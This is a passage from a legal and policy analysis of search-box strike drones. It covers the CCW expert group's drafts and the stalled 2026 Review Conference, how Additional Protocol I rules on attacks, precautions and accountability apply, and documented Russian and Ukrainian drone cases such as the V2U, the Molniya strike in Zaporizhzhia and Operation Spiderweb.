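Governments have been moving towards this view in the expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. This test concerns foresight and does not depend on who selected the target.

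The draft treats limits on the box as ways to pass this test. It says states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake on its own. They should also keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" and use it only against military objects. The draft uses "should" for these measures, although its prohibition is absolute.

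The GGE on LAWS asked for less than the ICRC in several places:

- The draft doesn't restrict targets to objects that are military by nature.
- It doesn't require civilians to be absent.
- It accepts a self-destruct mechanism as an alternative to letting a person switch the weapon off, with no requirement to show that supervision wasn't feasible.

The drone in the worked example could probably comply with most of the listed measures. Its box is a defined perimeter, the operator has set the time and the type of target, it can strike only once, and its designers could make it destroy itself at the end. It could meet all of those conditions even if the box covered a busy road, so any further restriction would have to come from the prohibition on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit.

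The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript of a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told the meeting that the agreed elements require control and human judgement and include measures for exercising them. But the limits in the final text may differ from those in the December draft. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced many last-minute changes, some fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been deleted.

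Shortly before the group adopted the report, Turkey said that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic UN transcript. On that reading, a search by a jammed drone could be acceptable if people had set the limits well beforehand.

The label still matters, however. In den Bosch recorded in the same UN transcript how the group understood the exception for a "specific group of targets". The people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined those targets themselves, and a class of targets within which the system picks the objects doesn't qualify. The two boxes therefore get the same labels as they did under the June 2026 draft.

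In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged governments not to weaken this definition, which it called the foundation for all the provisions that follow. Even if the contents of the box matter more than the label when an officer decides whether to launch, the label determines whether the officer has to follow these particular rules.

The Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing on any such rules. During its new two-year mandate, the expert group may recommend the legal form of an instrument, including a binding protocol, according to Anews. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, cites diplomats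 who said that some formal sessions had earlier been cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure. Ukraine, which has an interest in drones that can survive jamming, was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

The ICRC regretted the outcome and noted that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed negotiations. Limits on area and time are now left to talks that could run until late 2028.

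### Limits without agreed numbers

There is no agreed maximum size or duration for a search box, and neither the ICRC's papers nor the December draft gives a figure. A sceptic could fairly say that this makes the limits worthless, because a commander who wants a box of 500 square kilometres can always claim that the circumstances allowed it.

The usual reply is that limits must depend on context, and the arithmetic supports this. The same drone, searching a box of the same size for the same half hour, could produce anything from no false matches to only false matches. A maximum area that made sense in a town would be much too strict on the high seas, far from shipping lanes, while one that made sense at sea would let a drone search an entire city. A fixed maximum could also do harm if commanders came to treat any box below it as safe.

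But saying that limits depend on context leaves open who judges it. Russia told the preparatory meeting for the UN conference that states should decide the specific forms and methods of human control. Austria warned at the same meeting about many different national approaches and interpretations. If every government decides for itself what its boxes may contain, outsiders will struggle to say that any box was too big.

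Treaties have used fixed numbers for weapons before. The ICRC notes that the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon from its ban only if, among other things, it has fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each is designed to detect and engage a single target object. Ten is an arbitrary cutoff, but it is useful because anyone can check it by counting. Governments could likewise cap the search time of drones that nobody can supervise, and still require commanders to stay well below the cap when the situation calls for it.

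Another option is to fix the acceptable risk and use it to set the size of the box. At the busy junction, where the drone sees three civilian vehicles a minute and flags 1 percent of them, a commander willing to accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of flagging a civilian vehicle could search for about 20 seconds. Over an empty desert, the same commander could search until the battery ran out. For a known group of tanks, the rule could require the drone to arrive before they could have reached the edge of the box, which in the worked example means within six minutes of the sighting.

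Rules like these would be as strict as the situation required, but they would depend on figures that people in a hurry may not have. Someone has to count the traffic and test the software on tractors at dusk as well as on tanks at noon. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate such a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. By that standard, an operator who doesn't know what the drone might mistake for a tank shouldn't launch it, even into a very small box.

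## Where the laws of war place the decision to attack

Most of the ICRC's limits are proposals for a new treaty, but international humanitarian law (IHL) already applies to anyone who activates a search-box drone. IHL has no test for whether a person or a machine selected the target. A lawyer judging a strike would look at what the weapon hit, who planned or decided on the attack, and what those people checked beforehand.

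If the six tanks leave the known-group box and an enemy troop carrier drives in, the drone hits a vehicle that nobody selected, which counts against the mission under the Pentagon's directive. The strike is probably lawful under IHL, because the carrier is a military vehicle, as the tanks were. IHL would normally prohibit a strike on an armoured ambulance, even if the operator had selected it on a screen and tracked it until the strike.

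### Which states have to follow the rules

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are parties. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, the treaty had 175 parties as of June 2025, the United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel didn't sign it.

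States outside the treaty still have to follow customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding. The ICRC pairs the treaty's targeting rules with customary ones from its own study: rule 8 on what counts as a military objective, rules 11 to 13 on indiscriminate attacks, and rules 15 to 21 on precautions. American officials have criticised that study's methods, so the United States may dispute the exact wording of a rule. But it said in a 2024 submission that IHL already provides the framework for these weapons. The ICRC thinks new rules are needed as well, partly because states disagree about what the existing ones require.

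### What Additional Protocol I requires

| Article | Rule | What the operator has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 49(1) | Attacks are "acts of violence against the adversary" | Whether activation is already part of the attack |
| 52(2) | An object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and hitting it offers a definite military advantage at the time | Whether everything that could match the profile would meet both conditions |
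| 51(4) | Indiscriminate attacks are illegal, including any that nobody directs at a specific military objective | Whether "armoured vehicles in this box" is specific enough |
| 51(5)(a) | Nobody may bombard several separate objectives in a populated area as if they were one | Whether the box lumps together scattered targets in a town |
| 57(2)(a) | Planners must do everything feasible to verify targets, choose means that minimise civilian harm, and call off attacks likely to cause excessive harm | What they can find out before activation |
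| 57(2)(b) | People must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive | Whether anyone could find this out and stop the drone in time |

The second condition in Article 52(2) is easy to overlook. A burnt-out tank may still match the target profile, but destroying it again gains no military advantage, so strictly speaking it has become a civilian object. Even a good profile therefore can't establish everything the law requires.

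How much checking is "feasible" depends on what the attacker has. Algeria's declaration on joining the treaty, which WIPO reproduces, refers to the information and means available at the time. An army might therefore have to send a reconnaissance drone over the road junction first if it has one to spare.

Article 57(3) does use the word "selected". If an attacker can choose between several targets that offer a similar military advantage, it must select the one that endangers civilians least. A drone that attacks the first match it finds can't make that comparison, but its operator can compare search boxes before launch. If enemy armour uses two junctions and one of them is in a village, the operator should generally draw the box around the other.

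States and experts disagree about how much of the checking may be left to software, according to a SIPRI study by Boulanin and colleagues (2021). Some treat this as a technical matter. They think the weapon can apply the legal tests alone if engineers can turn them into reliable sensor criteria for a given situation. Others think the tests require human judgement however good the software becomes. Both groups expect the user to foresee whether the weapon could produce unlawful results.

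That argument doesn't have to be settled for the drone in the worked example, because people worked out whether a tank is a lawful target when they chose the profile. As the United States argued in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the machine itself does not have to make legal assessments. A person still has to make them, and on a jammed mission must finish before the search starts.

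### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57(2)(b) is the hardest rule to reconcile with a drone that nobody can recall. Both sides can use its wording to support their case, because the duty to cancel an attack arises when a problem "becomes apparent", without specifying to whom. A defender of such drones can argue that if nobody can see what the drone detects, nothing becomes apparent and nobody has failed to cancel.

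Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts reject this kind of reading and infer from the rule that a user must keep the weapon under some form of supervision and be able to stop it. Other states reply that this requirement would make many ordinary missiles unlawful, since nobody can call back a fire-and-forget missile after launch.

The comparison with missiles is partly fair. The treaty does not explicitly require a radio link, and reading that requirement into it would outlaw many current military practices. But a missile may fly for only a minute or two, while the drone searches for half an hour, which leaves much more time for something to go wrong and for somebody to notice.

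Suppose a scout radios headquarters ten minutes into the search that a convoy of evacuees is driving towards the box. The problem is now apparent to headquarters, so the duty to cancel applies, but headquarters can't reach the drone. It can still try to stop the convoy, an obvious precaution. If it fails, any legal fault probably lies in the earlier decision to use a weapon that nobody could recall on a road where such a convoy was foreseeable. The ICRC makes the related point that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

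### When a searching drone's attack begins

Additional Protocol I doesn't specify when an attack starts, though the starting point affects which information counts and when the duty to cancel the attack begins. This hardly matters for a rifle shot, because aiming, firing and hitting take a second or two, but it does matter for a drone that searches for half an hour.

The ICRC holds that each strike is a separate attack that begins when the user activates the weapon. Its main reason is that IHL requires people to assess an attack, and nobody can assess a strike by this kind of weapon after activating it. It also points to a 1996 treaty on mines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. Treating activation as the start of the attack also fits the ICRC's view that the user must judge every possible strike beforehand.

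If a strike in minute 25 is an attack that began in minute 0, then a drone that finds nothing was never part of an attack, even though the operator did the same thing in both cases. Nobody can know at activation whether an attack has begun. This is odd, but it does little practical harm because the operator has to make the same checks either way. It does suggest that the ICRC chose its starting point to keep human judgement inside the attack, rather than because the word "attack" naturally covers half an hour of searching.

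Boulanin and colleagues set out several other possibilities. One is to identify the act that sets off the attack, and the closest equivalent to laying a mine is activating the drone. They note a possible exception for a weapon that is activated elsewhere and starts searching only when it reaches its area. Another is to identify when a person or object is first in direct danger, which could be as early as the start of the search or as late as the moment the drone singles out one vehicle. The table applies these possibilities to the drone, and its last column is an inference.

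| When the attack begins | Reason for choosing that point | Consequence if nobody can recall the drone |
|---|---|---|
| When someone programs the box, time window and profile | This fixes what the drone may hit | The duty to cancel already applies while the drone is waiting for launch |
| At activation | No human action is needed after this | The user must assess every possible strike beforehand |
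| When the drone starts searching the box | Everything in the box is now in danger | The user must keep checking during the flight out, for as long as the link lasts |
| When the drone singles out a vehicle | Only now is that vehicle in direct danger | The attack begins when nobody can assess it, so all human judgement has to come from the planning |

The United States has resisted treating activation alone as an attack. In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), quoted by Boulanin and colleagues, it told other governments that merely activating a weapon "might not constitute an 'attack' at all". A single firing might also be only part of a larger attack.

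If the attack begins only when the drone finds a truck at minute 25, the operator was not yet attacking when drawing the box, but still had a duty to verify targets and choose a suitable weapon beforehand. Article 57(2)(a) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and planning happens before an attack begins. For a drone that loses its link at activation, the choice of starting point makes little difference.

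When the attack begins matters more if the link survives for part of the mission. An operator might activate the drone 20 minutes' flight from the box, then learn while it is in flight that a market has opened at the junction. If the attack has already begun, the operator has a duty to cancel it. If the attack starts later, a defender of the mission might say there is nothing to cancel yet, but a commander who let the drone fly on would still be deciding to attack a place with a market in it. In both cases, the sensible legal advice is to turn the drone round.

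No treaty article sets a fixed limit on how old the operator's judgement may be. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) recorded one view that human judgement has to be close in time to the attack to be meaningful. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the prevailing view is that the acceptable delay depends on the surroundings. A judgement about empty desert may hold for hours, while one about a market may be out of date before the drone arrives.

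The end of an attack is a little clearer, and could come when the drone uses its warhead, stops searching or destroys itself. If the link came back and the commander changed the profile from "armoured vehicle" to "truck", it would be hard to call this the same attack. A new attack presumably requires new checks.

### Whether the land inside the box can be the target

Someone defending the expected-area box could argue that it is aimed at a specific military objective because the land itself is the objective. This argument has some merit. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that "a specific area of land may be a military objective", as recorded in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*. However, the land's destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

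An army may shell a mountain pass to keep the enemy from coming through, even if nobody is there yet. The target is then the pass itself. A junction inside a drone's search box isn't a target in this way. The operator drew the box to find vehicles, and if none comes, the drone doesn't attack anything.

The size of the box is another problem. Controlling the junction might offer a definite advantage, but that is much harder to say of 20 square kilometres that include farms and back roads. One small warhead also won't neutralise an area that large.

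The argument works better for a longer operation. If a commander kept armed drones over the junction day and night, enemy drivers might stop using it. The drones would then have closed the junction much as a minefield would, and one could reasonably say that the commander was neutralising it.

Even so, this wouldn't make the vehicles on it lawful targets. A drone that detects a civilian car with its sensor and dives on it is attacking the car, even if the commander calls the land the target. The damage is therefore not incidental, as it could be if a shell fired at the pass missed and hit the car. The distinction matters because incidental damage is lawful if it isn't excessive and the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Under Australia's declaration, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, the rule limiting attacks to military objectives does not deal with incidental damage from an attack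 on a military objective.

Boulanin and colleagues, citing American kill-box manuals, report that some states presume anyone or anything in defined areas of heavy fighting to be a legitimate target. However, kill-box doctrine appears to require pilots to identify what they attack. Other states and campaigners dispute the presumption, and Boulanin and colleagues conclude that location alone is arguably not enough.

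If three tanks are parked in different streets of a town, an operator who calls the whole search box one objective comes very close to doing what Article 51(5)(a) forbids. An operator who says that the drone will examine each vehicle separately has a stronger position, but is no longer claiming that the land is the target. It is less clear how far the article limits programming a weapon to attack several separate targets in one mission. Boulanin and colleagues ask whether each target would need fresh authorisation, or whether it is enough that they all belong to one larger, coherent military objective.

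### How the rules apply to the two boxes

The known-group box is easy to justify at first, because the six enemy tanks are military objectives, somebody has seen them, and it makes no legal difference which one the drone hits. Verification is the weak point, because the sighting is 20 minutes old by activation. If the operator could easily have looked again, the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify the target probably required it. If the tanks have gone, the legal question becomes what else in the box could match the profile, as it is for a box where nobody has seen anything.

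Whether an expected-area box is lawful depends on what "specific military objective" means in Article 51(4). SIPRI found that lawyers disagree about whether a class of targets can qualify. If it can't, an operator who sends a drone to look for tanks in a desert is launching an indiscriminate attack, even if there are no civilians for miles.

That result is hard to accept, and the rest of the treaty's sentence offers a way to avoid it. It describes indiscriminate attacks as those that are "consequently" of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. A search of empty desert is not of that nature. The ICRC's approach fits this part of the text better, because the user doesn't have to know which vehicle the drone will hit, only that it will be a military objective.

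So the expected-area box could be lawful over the desert, but on the ICRC's reading it almost certainly isn't over a busy road. The United States also leaves room for such missions. Its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) includes among its uses of autonomy selecting and engaging targets that the operator "did not know of" at activation, which fairly describes the expected-area box.

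The United Kingdom measures military advantage against "the attack considered as a whole", so a commander using many drones might want to justify a strike with little value of its own by pointing to what the other drones achieved. The ICRC would allow this only where the strikes belong together, such as strikes on the radars of one air-defence system. Six drones sent after one tank company might qualify, but ten drones sent to ten unrelated junctions probably wouldn't. Neither case would give the commander permission to hit civilian vehicles by mistake.

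### A civilian truck in minute 25

Suppose the drone has found nothing for 25 minutes. A civilian truck carrying farm machinery under a tarpaulin drives into the box, its outline scores above the threshold, and the drone dives on it and kills the driver.

The driver's death doesn't by itself prove that anyone broke the law. Legality depends mainly on what people knew, or could have found out, before activation. If the army had closed the road and flown a reconnaissance drone over it just before launch, and the software had passed tests on local trucks, the operator may have done everything feasible. If a driver got round the roadblock and was killed anyway, the death would be a tragic mistake, but the attack would probably not be unlawful.

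On the ICRC's reading, if the road was open and busy, the launch was probably already an indiscriminate attack, and it would have been just as unlawful if the drone had hit a tank in minute 3. If lawfulness depended only on results, an operator could make an indiscriminate launch lawful by being lucky.

The drone attacked the truck itself, because the software mistook it for armour. That differs from the risk to civilians near a target, some of which armies do accept. A defender might still call the risk to the truck incidental harm, to be weighed against the good chance of destroying a tank. But treating expected misidentifications this way would let a commander offset attacks on civilian vehicles against successful attacks on tanks, which is hard to reconcile with the separate duty to verify each target.

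The 25-minute window matters too. If farm traffic passes through the junction at the same time every day, the operator should have known about it and set a shorter one. A truck diverted from a road ten kilometres away because of an accident would be much harder to foresee.

### Who could answer for the truck

Even if the attack was unlawful, it may not have been a war crime. Boulanin and colleagues list four things that a prosecutor has to establish:

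- A person's conduct, connected to an armed conflict, caused or contributed to what happened. A machine can't be a defendant.
- The violation was serious enough to count as a war crime.
- The person had the required state of mind.
- The person took part in a way that the law recognises, such as committing the crime, ordering it or assisting it.

The operator's state of mind is probably the main obstacle. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which many lawyers take to include recklessness. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires knowledge and intent, and many lawyers think knowingly taking a risk doesn't meet that standard. In the earlier example of the busy junction, the drone had a 37 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. An operator who knew that figure and launched anyway was arguably reckless, but didn't intend to hit a civilian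 vehicle and couldn't be nearly certain that the drone would.

An operator who activates a search box that someone else planned may not really have decided on the attack. But if the operator could see school buses on the map feed before launch, the fact that a headquarters drew the box would be no defence.

The commander can be criminally liable for ordering an unlawful attack or for failing to control subordinates who commit crimes. The second ground doesn't apply if the operator committed no crime, because a drone isn't a subordinate that can commit one. A prosecutor would then need to show that the commander's own decision was criminal, for example that the commander knew the road was full of civilian traffic and ordered the launch anyway.

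Lawyers also disagree about whether one person must be responsible for the whole decision. Boulanin and colleagues report one view that the commander who authorises activation is responsible, because that person is best placed to judge the situation, and another that everyone in the chain who contributes to the targeting shares responsibility. Critics fear that sharing responsibility lets each person blame the next. Supporters answer that modern armies already divide decisions, and that this works if the chain of command records who decided what.

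The developer is the hardest person to hold legally responsible. Suppose an engineer knew from tests that the software mistook tarpaulin-covered trucks for troop carriers, and left this out of the manual. An operator who relied on the manual might have a good defence, and much of the moral blame would shift to the engineer. But the engineer may have written the manual years before the war, with no intention of helping anyone commit a crime. The Rome Statute's rule on assisting a crime requires that the person act for the purpose of facilitating it, and an engineer who hid a defect to save a contract would rarely have that purpose. National law on negligence or defective products might provide a stronger case against the engineer, depending on the country.

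In 2019 governments disagreed over whether autonomy could leave a gap in accountability. The gap is clearest in criminal law, since several people can each contribute to a wrongful strike without any of them having the mental state required for a crime. The state is easier to hold responsible because it answers for what its armed forces do, and the truck driver's family wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended the death. They would still need to show that the attack broke a rule. If the army had closed the road, tested the software and checked the search box, the family might have no claim under IHL.

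## How the question applies to drones used in Ukraine

The worked example fully describes what the operator drew and what the drone did. For drones used in Ukraine, outsiders have to work this out from wreckage, video, official statements and interviews with manufacturers. They can often tell whether a drone carried a radio, but seldom what area its users set.

The best-documented drones that seem to search and strike without a link to an operator are Russian. Ukrainian crews mostly describe choosing the target themselves, but a Ukrainian manufacturer and a former defence minister have described missions similar to drawing a search box around the area where a target is expected.

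### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a small strike drone that Russia has used in combat since February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the drone's parts in June 2025. The agency said the drone's key feature is "its ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

The agency had the parts, so its evidence on the hardware is good. The parts include an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition software on board, and only one satellite-navigation module, which suggests the designers expected jamming. But a camera and a computer don't prove that a drone picks its own targets, since it can use both to navigate by comparing the ground with stored photographs. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says only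 that the drone could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if the Russians had trained its software well.

The early V2Us also carried a modem. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a modem that worked with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network. United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* adds that operators could use this link to fly the drone manually. So a pilot may have been flying the drone in any V2U strike from the spring of 2025.

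According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, V2U drones that the Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, but those from October and November had no external communications. CSIS calls this a clear transition toward fully autonomous operation. The lack of communications is strong evidence that nobody could steer or stop the later drones, but weaker evidence about who chose their targets, because a drone sent to fixed coordinates doesn't need a modem either.

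The software matters more on this point. CSIS reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5, a widely used program that finds objects in a picture and labels them by type. That would give the drone a target profile, or several. (CSIS also says the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which is an odd way to describe a program that sorts objects into categories.)

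CSIS reports that in May 2025, seven V2U drones left a preplanned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. If that is right, the drones went beyond the limits that planners set. But V2Us still had modems in June and July, so a pilot may have redirected these seven. We would also need a copy of the mission plan to be sure that they left it.

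It can be hard to tell from a drone's flight path whether software or a pilot is steering it. ZALA Aero, which makes Russia's Lancet drone, says the Lancet has hit fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that it looked more like a human pilot's flying, although hitting such a fast target might suggest that guidance software made the final approach.

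We can only infer who sets the V2U's area and target types. Somebody loads terrain photographs before the flight, so planners decide where the drone can navigate. Somebody also trains the software and decides which categories it should attack. This doesn't show that planners mark out an area where the drone may strike. If they don't, the only limit is its range, which CSIS estimates at 40 to 60 km. A circle with a radius of 40 km covers about 5,000 square kilometres, or 250 times the box in the worked example. That is an upper limit for a 40 km range, because a drone that flew to the edge would have no battery left for searching.

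Analysts disagree about what to call the V2U, and some are inconsistent. In July 2026 CSIS wrote that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later in the same paper it wrote that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. It was probably using two standards. By end-to-end autonomy, CSIS means that a drone can take a goal, plan its own route, find the target and choose how to strike it. A V2U following a route planned by people wouldn't meet that standard, but it could still pick its own targets, which is all that the Pentagon's definition requires. CSIS doesn't explain this difference, and it calls the V2U "fully autonomous" in the sentence right after saying that nobody has achieved end-to-end autonomy. Just Security says that the V2U can reportedly carry out an "end-to-end kill chain" without an operator.

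### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The most detailed public evidence comes from a different Russian drone, the Molniya, a cheap aircraft made of foam and plywood. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. According to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), human operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once it got close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

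Different parts of this account rest on different kinds of evidence:

- Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that two recovered drones contained Jetson Orin computers.
- Ukrainian officials said that the drones had no antennas and that the computer from the attack was unencrypted, so they could read the stored terrain images and the types of target the software was trained to attack.
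- Ukrainian air defence officials also said that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which gave off radio traffic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

A target list read from a drone's computer is much better evidence than a guess based on its flight, though Ukrainian officials have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Other outlets add little independent support. Tom's Hardware and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) both draw on the New York Times investigation. Kateryna Bondar, who told the newspaper that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system, also co-wrote the July CSIS paper.

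Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The deaths therefore don't seem to have come from the software choosing the wrong object. A pilot could have made the same mistake, though one with a working camera might have seen the wall or the people in time to turn away.

Kramer quotes two people whose descriptions of the drone match the two sides of the argument about selection, though they could easily agree on every fact about the flight. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called it "a preprogrammed tool" trained to track specific objects. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that "machines are making decisions to strike".

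The attack seems to be one of a series of tests. Local officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming autonomous drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) cites Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, who said that V2Us attacked gas stations in Kharkiv in May.

Most Molniyas work differently. According to CSIS, the mass-produced versions have a basic homing system, in which an operator locks on to an object and the software follows it without recognising what it is. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025 alone. Because both kinds use the same airframe, a witness on the ground couldn't tell whether a person or software had picked the object.

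### Ukrainian crews who choose the target first

Ukrainian crews have used the Bumblebee, a small quadcopter, on more than a thousand combat flights. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one flight near the border village of Borysivka. Reconnaissance had found signs of a Russian drone team moving into abandoned warehouses, and jamming had already brought down two ordinary drones sent after the team. The Bumblebee's navigator compared the camera picture with a digital map and confirmed the building. The pilot locked on and flipped a switch, and the drone dived, lost its link near the ground and hit the outer wall.

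A person clearly selected that warehouse. It is less clear whether any Russians were inside, and nobody knows if the strike hurt anyone. The crew chose the building based on "signs", so selecting it themselves didn't make them very certain about who would be hit.

A lock can also fail. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. The operator had still chosen the vehicle, even though the software lost track of it.

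Ukrainian officials often say how much of an attack they have automated, which reveals little about who or what selects the targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that new systems for intercepting Russian drones automate up to 95 percent of an engagement. But according to Odessa Journal, an operator watches the incoming drones, selects one and authorises the strike, so selection is in the part that is not automated.

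Firstpost cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal account in which three Ukrainian drones flew toward a Russian position and decided among themselves when to strike. If people had picked the position, the drones chose only the timing, which the Pentagon allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do.

Operation Spiderweb is a harder case. In June 2025 Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final "target groups" by hand on their screens, and that if a drone lost its signal, its software could adjust the flight path, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. "Target groups" could mean that operators marked individual aircraft, or that they marked a row of them and left the software to choose one if the link failed.

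### Ukrainian drones that searched an area

The clearest description of a Ukrainian search-box mission comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company. He told New Scientist about a 2024 trial in which his drones went to the front in what he called "Terminator mode", with no video feed or any other link. "Everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead", he said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. He said his company had not repeated the trial. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* puts the number of drones at ten.

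The evidence that the autonomous drones killed anyone is weak. According to AI Directory, which summarises the New Scientist report, crews later flew piloted drones over the area, saw "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. The trial reportedly took place near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town where many other weapons could have killed the soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treated the claim as unconfirmed.

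A week later the New York Times published remarks by Fedorov that make the story more believable. He said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as far back as 2024, and that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Fedorov was in a position to know, but he has long promoted drone warfare and may have been talking about the same trial, so his remarks don't independently confirm the story.

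Ukraine may now use area searches routinely. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Nick Brown, an analyst at Janes, who says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of its Hornet drones "towards a rough target area over 100 miles away" and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them. Recent strikes have hit supply vehicles on the roads linking Russia with occupied southern Ukraine.

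If that description is complete, the Hornet searches an expected-area box on a very large scale. But Brown is an outside analyst, and "use AI to direct them" could include a person who watches a video link and approves each target. Experts interviewed by a Ukrainian news agency disagree about how autonomous drones have become. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one says that AI selects and recognises the targets in practically all the long-range strikes on Russian logistics that Ukrainian units show. Another thinks it is too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons, but describes a drone that searches for its target independently after an operator guides it to the area. He evidently doesn't count that as full autonomy, although the ICRC would.

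A Ukrainian commander told New Scientist that his unit uses only semi-autonomous tools and that a person still picks the target and starts the attack. His statement is credible for his unit, but Fedorov's account of the Crimean tests shows that it isn't true of the whole army.

### How the cases come out under the three views

The classifications below are inferences from these accounts. The foresight column indicates whether the people who launched the drone could have known well enough what it might hit.

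| Case | US directive | ICRC definition | Foresight | Missing fact that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2U with no modem | Autonomous | Autonomous | Unknown | Whether planners gave it a particular target or only an area |
| Molniya at the gas station | Probably semi-autonomous | Autonomous if each tank is a separate target | Good, which makes the launch worse | What it would have done if it had not found the station |
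| Bumblebee at the warehouse | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Good for the building, poor for the people inside | Whether it would seek a new target after losing its lock |
| Operation Spiderweb | Semi-autonomous | Depends on what operators marked | Fairly good, on a military airfield | Whether software chose among the aircraft |
| 2024 trial near Chasiv Yar | Autonomous | Autonomous | Doubtful | Who else was in the area |
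| Hornet on supply roads | Autonomous if nobody approves targets | Autonomous on the same condition | Depends on the traffic | Whether an operator approves each target over a link |

The gas station strike is harder to classify than the headlines suggest, because it depends on what counts as one target. If the target was the whole station, a person selected it and the software only chose where to hit it, much as the newest Lancets reportedly aim for weak points on a vehicle. The drone then wasn't autonomous under either definition. If each propane tank was a separate target, the operator selected a small group of tanks and the software picked one. The Pentagon would still call that semi-autonomous. The ICRC would probably call it autonomous, as it does with sensor-fuzed shells fired at a known column.

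Both of those readings assume the drone would attack only at that station. If it would instead have flown on after missing the station and dived on any propane tank it recognised, its users had launched a search across the city with "propane tank" as the target profile. In that case, the drone was autonomous under both definitions.

The gas station attack also shows why the label matters less morally than people think. People chose more narrowly here than in most cases where software helped choose what to hit. They picked a single site in a city, and the danger to civilians there was obvious. Unless the station was serving Ukraine in a way that made it a military objective, the attack was unlawful whether a person or software chose the tank.

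Spiderweb's operators could foresee the result better than the Bumblebee's crew could foresee who was in the warehouse, even if the software chose which aircraft to hit after the link failed. Military aircraft are military objects by nature, parked ones rarely move, and few things on an airfield look like them. The ICRC might still classify some of the Spiderweb drones as autonomous.

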